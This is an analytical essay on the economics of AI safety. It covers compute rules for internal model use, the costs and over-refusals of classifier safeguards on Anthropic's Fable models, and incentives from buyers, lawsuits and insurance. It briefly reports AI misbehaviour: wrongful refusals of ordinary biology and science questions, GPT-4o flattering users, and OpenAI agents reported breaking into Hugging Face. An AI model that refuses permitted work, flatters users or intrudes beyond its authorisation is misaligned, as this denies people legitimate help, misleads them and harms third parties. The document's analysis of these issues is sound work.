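*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the allocation paper, separates two sources of danger. One grows with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Withholding a model from the public removes neither danger, though it may reduce the first, since fewer copies are running for fewer people. But an internal model may also have access to the company's code, its experiments and the training of its successor,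 and few customers would give a model that much access to anything so important.

Internal use could also bring the next dangerous model sooner. Suppose a developer stops selling its best model, customer demand for its chips falls by a third, and it gives the spare chips to capability research. With Gan's shares as the starting point, research would rise from 50% to 65% of compute and, by the square-root rule, run about 14% faster. The public would be safe from the current model, but the developer would reach a more powerful one sooner. Withholding the model would make much more sense if the developer gave the spare chips to safety research instead.

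A company that keeps a model for its own work also loses the scrutiny that comes with release, because outsiders cannot use the model. Customers of a released model find faults that testers missed, independent researchers publish them, and journalists and regulators ask questions.

Anthropic's experience suggests that even insiders can miss a speed-up in a company's research, in which case outsiders have little chance of spotting it. In a November 2 amendment to its prospectus, the company conceded that it had failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research promptly, and that it might again notice only afterwards, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also warned that capabilities might improve faster than it could develop and check safeguards for them.

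Releasing a model also has dangers. A company shouldn't sell a model that could help kill millions of people so that customers can find its faults. Outside testers could examine it inside the company instead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts evaluators working within the company but insists that any slowdown apply to the whole industry.

### Rules for internal use

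Restrictions on customers do little to control how a developer uses its own models, so several recent proposals would regulate internal use directly, mainly by limiting the compute or models it may use for research.

Gan's companion paper describes options from the AI Futures Project. One would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Under Gan's square-root rule, capability research would then run at about a third of the speed it reaches with 50% of compute. Anthropic gave paying customers at most 27% of its compute in early 2026, so such a rule would require it to more than double their share. The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may create, for example to 1% per month as judged by outside assessors. This limit would cover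 both internal and public use, but it would require someone to measure the risk.

Another option would be to make developers wait, for example nine months, before using a new model for AI research. This is almost the reverse of keeping a model internal, because the developer could sell its newest model to a hospital or a bank while its own researchers had to work with an older one. A regulator would need to check which model the researchers were using, which may be easier than checking whether a particular experiment counts as safety research or capability research. The delay would not stop criminals from buying the newest model, so it would have to come with restrictions on customers.

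Developers have accepted much weaker rules so far. In a September 2026 White House accord, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. Independent auditors and a committee of each company's board are to check the controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't reserve any compute for safety research.

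In a statement reproduced by Clark, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic also stated in its November 2 amendment, IT之家 reports, that it doesn't plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge of the work. If AI-assisted research is as valuable as the prospectus suggests, keeping to that plan would mean giving up some of the speed the company says it needs to stay ahead.

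## What a safety restriction costs the company that adopts it

A developer can hardly estimate what slowing its own research would cost, but it can more easily make a rough estimate for restrictions on the models it sells.

The cost of a restriction is the profit a developer gives up by adopting it. Any harm the restriction prevents is counted separately, so that it can be compared with the cost. For example, a safeguard that costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of damage is expensive but still worth having.

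The cost of a restriction also depends on what the developer would have done without it. Claude Fable 5's classifiers made Anthropic money if the company would otherwise not have sold the model, but lost it customers if it would have sold the model unrestricted. Most complaints about safeguards are based on comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one. That is also the right comparison for everyday decisions, such as how strictly to set a filter on a model already on sale.

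### The parts of the cost

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that critics of Fable's safeguards need to be precise about which parts cause harm. A discussion of the safeguards' costs needs the same precision, because different people notice different parts.

| Part of the cost | How a developer can measure it | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Weeks of waiting, multiplied by the profit lost per week | Managers and investors |
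| Wrongful refusals | Share of harmless requests blocked in a sample, and how many of the affected customers leave | Users in the blocked fields |
| Added compute and response time | Extra chip time per request, and extra seconds before an answer | The developer, and users if answers slow down |
| Lost autonomy | Number of approvals an agent needs, multiplied by the average wait | Whoever has to approve the steps |
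| Burdens on customers | Contracts lost or postponed, and hours of legal and security work | Customers' lawyers and security staff |

Lost autonomy is probably the hardest of these to see in a developer's accounts. Suppose a coding agent needs an hour to do a job and must stop 12 times for approval. If the engineer takes five minutes on average to respond, the job takes two hours. If the engineer goes home after the third approval, it won't finish until the next morning. The developer still sells the same number of tokens for that job, but the customer may give the agent fewer jobs. An engineer who has approved a hundred harmless steps may also stop reading them, so the customer still waits for approvals but gets little protection from them.

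The term "alignment tax" now usually means a loss of capability caused by safety training, though people sometimes use it for all of these costs. The researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the phrase to Eliezer Yudkowsky, used it in a 2019 talk for the extra cost of building an AI that does what its developers intend. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used it for the drop in some models' scores on standard language tests after training on human feedback.

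A restriction can cost a company a great deal without any alignment tax in this narrower sense. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as the less restricted Mythos 5 in sessions where no classifier is triggered. The classifiers limit who can use the model for what, without reducing its ability.

### What happens to a flagged request

Classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. They also check everything else the model reads, so a file or a web search result can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, three kinds of request can lead to a "fallback", in which a less capable model answers instead:

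- Offensive cybersecurity, such as building attack tools, goes to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable can help with routine security work, but Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates.
- Much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, including virology, toxicology and drug design, goes to Claude Opus 5.
- A narrow set of tasks in building frontier models also goes to Opus 5.

Fable blocks attempts to extract its reasoning outright, with no substitute answer.

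When a request is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, and the conversation moves to a weaker model until the user switches back. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops, so the same wrongful refusal can mean a slightly worse answer for one customer and a failed job for another.

Customers also pay for some refusals. When a classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it if the subject is biology, frontier model development or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). It says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it wrongly blocks requests least often in these categories. It doesn't charge for requests stopped at this point in other categories, such as cybersecurity. A biologist with a harmless question may pay for a refusal,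 and Anthropic loses revenue only if the biologist spends less afterwards.

Hiding a restriction can also hurt the company. Users who don't know about a safeguard will naturally blame the model for a bad answer, and if they find out later, they have reason to doubt its good answers too. At first, Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that deliberately worsened its answers about frontier model development. After criticism, Anthropic made these safeguards visible and told Fortune that "we made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more wrongful refusals as it refined them.

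The restrictions on distillation and frontier model development may also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Anthropic says it restricts distillation because a copied model could reach the public without safeguards, which is a real danger. But making a product harder to copy also benefits the company commercially, which offsets some of the restriction's cost and gives the company an obvious reason to describe it as a safety measure.

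### How often Fable blocks legitimate work

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average involved a fallback to a weaker model, but the rate varied widely between fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though Fable later answered it normally.

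Benchmarks show the damage better than single anecdotes do. The testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, then recalculated its scores with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93% to 56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Fable must therefore have sent at least 37% of these questions to Opus 4.8, which answered them correctly.

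Wrongful refusals were very common in science, but with the fallback, most of them did little harm to a user who only wanted the right answer to an exam question. The fallback would help much less with work that only the stronger model can do, which is presumably what customers pay the higher price for.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the gain went to people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

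Anthropic could have waited for the better classifier before launching Fable, but says this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A six-week delay would have cost over $500 million at $88 million a week, the lowest of the three hypothetical figures for what a delay costs Anthropic. Waiting would have been the better commercial choice only if biologists were very valuable customers. By launching first, Anthropic could earn money from the model while reducing the wrongful refusals.

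### How much computing a classifier needs

Narrower classifiers have become much cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using it to screen traffic to Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to compute.

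*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the previous version, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish a true increase of 0.3 percentage points from one of 0.5.

Most of the saving came from not running a compute-heavy classifier on every request. Cunningham and colleagues first built a more accurate classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which used about 50% more compute than the 2025 system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only about a tenth of traffic reached the larger one. Together with other efficiency improvements, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes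 while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute, and it cut the remaining overhead by a factor of eight. As a rough check, increasing the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead by half gives about 36%, and dividing that by the total saving of a little over 40 gives slightly under 1%.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing its safeguards are practical. Sharma and colleagues called their classifiers practically viable in 2025, but the 2026 paper states that the same overhead and refusal rate "limited the deployment viability" of that system. Perhaps developers are more open about a safeguard's drawbacks once they have a replacement that reduces them.

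The 0.05% also can't be compared directly with Fable's 5%, because it counts requests while Fable's figure counts sessions, and one session can contain many requests. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of requests at random and each session had 100 requests, it would interrupt 4.9% of sessions. In practice, someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another, so the flags would cluster in fewer sessions and the share would be lower. Fable's classifiers cover far more subjects than the weapons filter and are very likely more intrusive, but the hundredfold gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much more.

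### The customers who couldn't use it

Some businesses objected more to Fable's data rules than to its refusals. Anthropic keeps all requests and answers for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many sessions and accounts. Many companies had previously bought Claude under "zero data retention", which meant Anthropic stored nothing, but the standard terms for Fable don't offer this.

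Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* summarizes feedback from more than 100 customers. A business that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its own clients, change its contracts and arrange new audits. Law firms, banks and drug companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own staff to review anything the monitoring flagged. Many of these customers understood why Anthropic wanted the data, but found the models difficult to use if Anthropic held it.

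Anthropic's remedy, announced alongside Fable 5.1, lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems still check for misuse but send their warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

The remedy wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that in the meantime eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic had introduced retention because it thought monitoring over time was necessary, then suspended it for some large customers who found it too inconvenient. The classifiers that check each request still apply to these customers, and a regulated bank is less likely to develop bioweapons than an anonymous user. Even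 so, this is a fairly clear case of a company loosening a restriction because of its commercial cost.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. A small clinic that read the terms and chose another supplier would not be in that group. Identity checks can also lose customers without the company learning why, since people who give up halfway through an application rarely explain.

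### Dylan Patel's complaint

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models much less usable by adding over-aggressive classifiers to placate regulators, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*.

Anthropic had already conceded part of this at the June launch. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", which meant that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). OpenAI gave a similar warning about security work when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

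Patel's explanation fits some of the restrictions better than others. Anthropic added more cyber safeguards as part of an agreement with the US government, which had forced it to suspend Fable in June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that when the model returned in July, users complained that it was more restricted, and Anthropic admitted that some routine coding tasks would now fall back to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had imposed the broad biology filters at the launch, three days before the government's order. It could have been anticipating pressure from regulators, though its fear of helping someone make a weapon is enough to explain the filters.

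Whether the classifiers "severely" limit the model depends on the user. Most people never encounter them, while a drug developer can barely use Fable for work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to *Financial Times* figures relayed in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), so the classifiers evidently didn't stop the company from growing. But that revenue includes older and less restricted models, and the newspaper's headline suggests that Fable itself was losing users to cheaper tools. Nobody can say how many of those users left because of the classifiers without knowing why they chose something else.

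### Adding up the parts

Suppose a model brings in $10 billion a year in revenue and costs $5 billion to serve. A safeguard adds 2% to the serving cost, or $100 million. Its wrongful refusals also drive away customers who account for 0.5% of revenue. The developer loses $50 million in sales but saves $25 million by not serving those customers, a net loss of $25 million. In total, the safeguard costs $125 million a year.

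If researchers halve the wrongful refusals, and half as many customers leave as a result, the total cost falls by only $12.5 million. Halving the added compute would save $50 million, so the developer in this example should work on reducing the added compute first.

The result changes for a developer with higher margins. Anthropic spent about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. The table compares serving costs of 15 and 50 cents per dollar, with the same $10 billion of revenue and the same invented safeguard.

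| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Model costs $5 billion to serve | Model costs $1.5 billion to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | $100 million | $30 million |
| Margin lost with departing customers | $25 million | $42.5 million |
| Total | $125 million | $72.5 million |
| Total with half the wrongful refusals | $112.5 million | $51.25 million |
| Total with half the added compute | $75 million | $57.5 million |

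When a model is very profitable to run, its developer loses more profit with each customer who leaves, and the compute for a classifier costs relatively little. The developer therefore gains more from making its classifiers precise than from making them cheap to run.

A chip shortage can reverse this again. If every chip is busy and the developer can't rent more, the classifier takes up capacity that paying customers would have used. A 2% overhead then loses the developer almost $200 million in sales in either case, assuming the displaced customers would have paid average prices.

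The 0.5% is the least reliable number in the example because it's much harder to find out how many customers leave over wrongful refusals than to measure the other quantities. A developer can measure compute almost exactly and can estimate wrongful refusals by checking a sample of blocked requests. The best way to measure lost customers would be to give similar groups stricter and looser filters and compare their spending over several months, but a developer that believes the looser filter is dangerous can't responsibly run that experiment.

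### Do cheaper safeguards make AI safer?

If cost influences which safeguards developers adopt, research that makes safeguards cheaper and more precise should change what they adopt. For a developer that spends $5 billion a year serving its models, the 2025 classifiers would add almost $1.2 billion a year, and the 2026 system about $50 million. A developer may well accept the 2026 system's cost even if it hesitates to spend $1.2 billion.

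The history of these classifiers supports this only partly. Cunningham and colleagues describe the old costs as an obstacle, and by June Anthropic was running classifiers with much wider coverage on Fable. But it had already put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the cheaper design existed, because it was worried about weapons. A developer that is worried enough will pay for an expensive safeguard. Lower costs probably matter more for dangers the developer considers less urgent, and for developers with less money or less concern about safety.

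Cheaper safeguards can also lead developers to release more dangerous models. Suppose a developer sells an old model that causes $10 million of expected harm a year. Its new model would cause $400 million without safeguards, so the developer keeps it off the market. Then researchers invent a cheap classifier that prevents 95% of the harm, and the developer releases the new model. Expected harm is now $20 million a year, twice what the old model caused.

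Fable roughly fits this pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic had limited a similarly capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations. It released Fable to the public once it judged its safeguards robust enough, though it said they were unlikely to prevent every misuse. The release gave the public a very useful model but also added some risk. If Anthropic would have released the model anyway, better classifiers would simply have reduced the harm. Whether cheaper safeguards lower the total risk therefore depends largely on what the developer would have done without them, and on how far it uses the improvement to release stronger models.

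Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the model's classifiers would still block some harmless work. These classifiers wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a weaker model.

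## When buyers, courts and insurers make safety profitable

A company that only wants profit adopts a safety restriction when the losses it avoids for itself exceed the restriction's cost. It ignores other people's losses unless a customer, court or insurer makes it pay for them.

The hypothetical safeguard described earlier costs a developer $125 million a year in added compute and lost customers. If it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, society avoids an expected loss of $1 billion a year, eight times the cost of the safeguard. But if the developer could lose at most $5 billion, because that is all it owns, it avoids an expected loss of only $50 million a year and turns the safeguard down.

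The developer would change its mind if it expected to pay more than $12.5 billion, or an eighth of the damage, since 1% of $12.5 billion is $125 million. If the same safeguard cost $900 million, the developer would have to expect to pay for nine tenths of the damage. So when a safeguard is cheap compared with the harm it prevents, even crude ways of making companies pay may be enough.

A company can also choose to count other people's losses. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit. In the example, the safeguard spares outsiders $950 million of expected harm, and the developer is $75 million short of breaking even. The developer would adopt the safeguard if it valued each dollar of outsiders' losses at about eight cents. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what value it uses. Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus the company plays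 down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, partly to sound like a normal company.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that the prospectus treats catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. This is to be expected in a document written for investors, but Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document on how its products could harm everyone else, and offers a register of 103 AI risks as a starting point. The article's examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, come from other organisations' systems, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's own record. The proposal is still useful, because outsiders can't demand payment for harm that nobody has measured.

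### Who bears the harm

How much of a loss reaches the developer depends largely on who suffers it first.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | How it reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to a business client | The client | The client complains, pays less or leaves |
| Leaked customer data | The client and the people in its records | Cancelled contracts, claims for damages, fines |
| A user's self-harm | The user and the user's family | Lawsuits and bad publicity, often much later |
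| A mass-casualty event or loss of control over AI | Mostly people who bought nothing | Lawsuits, up to what the company can pay, and new laws |

The market handles wrong answers fairly well. If a chatbot keeps misquoting an insurance broker's prices, the broker will probably find out within weeks. It knows whose model it is using and can switch to another.

Leaks are rarer and harder to spot, but large clients worry about them in advance and have the lawyers to act on that worry, as they did when they objected to Anthropic's data rules for Fable. That case also shows the limits of buyers' pressure, because the clients were protecting their own data and the exemption they won weakened monitoring meant to protect other people.

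A bank choosing between two models gains almost nothing by picking the one less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. Even if the bank cared, it would struggle to tell which model that was, because such disasters are too rare for developers to have track records. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates product accidents from non-product accidents for much the same reason. Market forces add to the pressure from lawsuits to prevent product accidents, but they create too little pressure to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders.

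### Tsoy's model of a supplier and its clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety business clients will pay for when one AI provider serves several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer chatbots. A chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

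The provider and the agencies can both make such errors rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's data helps every agency. An agency's own data helps only that agency, but it fits the agency's work better. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the AI.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
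4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone maximises their own profit at each step and anticipates the later ones, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step. An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's, with the AI's initial safety counted as one unit. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, and b measures how expensive errors are. The exponent β sets how quickly errors fall as data grows, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because that data is less specific to the agency's work.

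In the third step, each agency has a target for total safety and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the provider supplies more, the agencies add less, but total safety never falls.

The agencies set higher targets than they would if they could all agree on one. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, but it ignores their loss when choosing its target. For example, with five agencies, moderately similar trips (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, the formulas give a target about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

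This extra safety isn't necessarily wasteful. Travellers also benefit when agencies' costs fall, and in the same example the target is about 3% below the level that would be best for companies and travellers together, even before counting the harm that errors do to travellers. With fiercer competition, the target can exceed this level too.

The provider's position is weaker, because it profits from safety only through its fees. Suppose it could spend $6 million on safety training that would save each of the five agencies $2 million. The training is worth doing, since it saves $10 million in total. But if the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider can raise its fees by only $5 million in total, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has spent the money.

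The provider's share of the gain also depends on how it charges. It gets half if it charges a fixed fee on top of its running costs. If it charges by the token, it gets about 43% in the five-agency example, because a token fee makes each sale more expensive for the agency, which then loses ground to its rivals. Businesses mostly pay frontier developers by the token, which in this model gives developers less reason to invest in safety than a fixed fee would.

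The provider doesn't always invest too little. It invests more when it has more agencies as clients, because the same training serves them all, and it may provide so much that the agencies stop adding their own. Competition between the agencies can then make them willing to pay more for safety than it is worth to the industry as a whole, which leads the provider to invest more.

Tsoy considers only everyday errors that become predictably rarer with more data, and excludes catastrophes. The main version has only one provider, so clients can't switch to a competitor. It also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, which rules out wrongful refusals. These are large omissions for frontier AI, but it is believable that clients who suffer from a model's mistakes will pay to prevent them, and that some of that money will reach the developer.

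### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic makes a similar case to investors. In its prospectus, it says that safety attracts business customers and warns that lapses would cost it revenue.

This is probably partly true, since businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and have good reasons to avoid an unreliable supplier. But "safety" covers several things that buyers value very differently. A company will pay extra for a model that doesn't invent figures or leak its files. It may tolerate a filter that stops other people from making weapons, but it has little reason to pay for one. Biologists who couldn't use Fable for their work would have paid to have the filter removed.

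Some restrictions also deter customers. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government stopped buying from it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

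OpenAI's results are a rough test of whether buyers punish a developer for harming outsiders. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet its revenue for that quarter rose by nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times. Any customers who left over the attack were too few to stop revenue from growing. But revenue might have grown faster without the attack, and many of the details came out only later.

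### When users like the harmful version

Consumers can reward a developer for behaviour that harms them. A flat-fee subscriber who chats all night costs more to serve and pays nothing extra, but the developer profits when people who enjoy the conversations keep their subscriptions or see more advertisements.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial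 seemed to like the update.

Users' approval was part of the problem, because OpenAI was relying on it to judge the model. Public ridicule then made the update embarrassing, and withdrawing it was easy because the previous version was ready to use. Milder flattery might have stayed, because users would have been less likely to post screenshots of it. Some users were attached to GPT-4o even without the update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, so many complained that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.

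Companion services depend on this kind of attachment. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and families sued it over the deaths of minors who had used it. In November 2025, with lawsuits pending and regulators asking questions, the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. The restriction was expensive because conversation was the company's product, and satisfied users seem unlikely to have demanded it.

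The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may not have caused it, since start-ups fail for many reasons. In December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. A business worth that much can't pay a $100 million judgment unless it has insurance or a richer co-defendant.

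### What lawsuits add

Legal liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, including harm to people who never bought its product. If the developer in the opening example were certain to pay for the whole $100 billion disaster, its private gain from the safeguard would be the same $1 billion as society's, and it would adopt it. In practice, its expected loss from a disaster is roughly

chance of the disaster × chance that the victims win × the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

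Trout uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for firms that lack the assets to cover their potential liabilities, like the developer with $5 billion.

The largest developers have much more to lose than that. Anthropic has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough in principle to cover the whole disaster, although it has also promised its suppliers hundreds of billions. The $125 million safeguard would be worth buying if Anthropic expected victims to win full damages more than one time in eight. The limit on assets therefore matters most for smaller developers and for much larger disasters, such as an engineered pandemic that costs trillions of dollars, and a court can't award damages at all for human extinction.

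Victims may find it hard to show who caused their loss. A hacker might use two companies' models and considerable skill of their own, and the records of what each model contributed may no longer exist, especially if a customer's contract forbids the developer to keep them. If victims have only a one-in-five chance of proving their case, the $50 million that the smaller developer gains from the safeguard falls to $10 million. Tsoy's main model exempts the provider from liability for a related reason. The provider doesn't fully control how its clients train and use the AI, so it is hard to decide who is to blame. Courts could raise damages to make up for the cases that victims never prove, but only as far as the company can pay.

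AI developers also have few past cases to learn from. A carmaker can use a century of judgments to estimate what a faulty brake will cost, but an AI developer has to guess how a court would treat an agent that attacked a stranger's computer. A company in a hurry can easily underestimate the damages.

Liability can also discourage companies from being open about danger. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic has warned investors its public statements about AI's dangers could be used against it in court. A developer that writes down its worries gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about a problem, which is a good reason to fix the problem but also a reason to avoid keeping records.

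### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit followed the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, and it avoids some of the difficulties that private victims face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. One covers public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. The other covers unfair competition, which includes misleading the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) mentions both the alleged danger to the public and the allegedly deceptive safety claims.

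Bonta's nuisance argument resembles an economist's argument about external harm. He argues in the complaint that people and organisations that use the internet shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The state can make this case on behalf of everyone, without waiting for thousands of people with small losses to hire lawyers, and it can act before the worst harm happens.

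The complaint accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that the company puts safeguards on the models it sells but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments and training. That would fit a company that responds only to its own losses, because customers notice how the product behaves but rarely see the tests. But there can be good reasons to test a model without safeguards, such as finding out what it is capable of, and the dispute is then about whether OpenAI contained and monitored the model properly. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

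The remedies differ from ordinary damages. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Fifty thousand violations would cost up to $125 million. If a court counted one misleading statement as a separate violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state is also seeking an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. A company under such an order has to adopt the required safeguard even if it loses money by doing so.

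The deception claim makes it riskier to use safety as a selling point. If OpenAI promised strict controls and didn't have them, the promise may be illegal even if the lack of controls alone would not be. Developers could respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones, which are cheaper but may not satisfy a bank's lawyers.

### What insurance adds

Insurance could make developers pay every year for the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose the law required the developer with $5 billion to insure itself for the full $100 billion. An insurer that could judge the risk accurately would cut the yearly premium by about $1 billion if the developer adopted the safeguard. That saving would lead the developer to adopt it even if it didn't care about the victims.

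Insurance protects what a company owns, so a company with $5 billion has no selfish reason to buy cover against losing $100 billion and wouldn't do so voluntarily. A company that expects the government to rescue it has even less reason, a problem that Trout calls charity hazard.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays when things go wrong, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by leaving part of each loss with the company, charging careful companies less, inspecting their work, or refusing to cover those that don't meet certain standards. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the carelessness, so that insurance reduces harm overall. Some insurers have paid for safety research and spread good practices, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety as paperwork and hide information.

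Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm third parties, and much less with small risks and faulty products, where the market already applies some pressure. One reason is that an overconfident founder may believe a disaster has almost no chance of happening, and then even unlimited liability has little effect. With insurance, the founder has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk, regardless of their own.

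Trout recommends that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. That insurer wouldn't need to underprice the risk because it would have no competitors, and its owners would have good reason to watch one another. The rule would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would in effect be paying itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to benefit from the growth of AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

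The lack of past losses is a serious problem for this plan. Suppose an insurer offers $20 billion of cover and can't tell whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% or 2%. The fair annual premium could be anywhere from $20 million to $400 million. The insurer also needs to know how much a particular safeguard reduces the risk, which is even harder to estimate. If it cautiously charges every developer the same high premium, a developer can't lower its premium by being more careful. Trout looks for precedents in insurance against cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, but insurers in most of those fields had some earlier disasters to study.

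Another problem is that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a warning from Anthropic that Nolan reports. But partial cover could still change a developer's decision. With a $20 billion policy, cutting the yearly chance of disaster by one percentage point would save the insurer $200 million in expected claims, more than the $125 million the safeguard costs. A developer would adopt the safeguard if the insurer passed on most of that saving, but the developer would first have to convince the insurer that the safeguard works.

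## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

A developer that thinks its new model needs another month of testing may release it anyway, because a rival could get there first.

### A game with two companies

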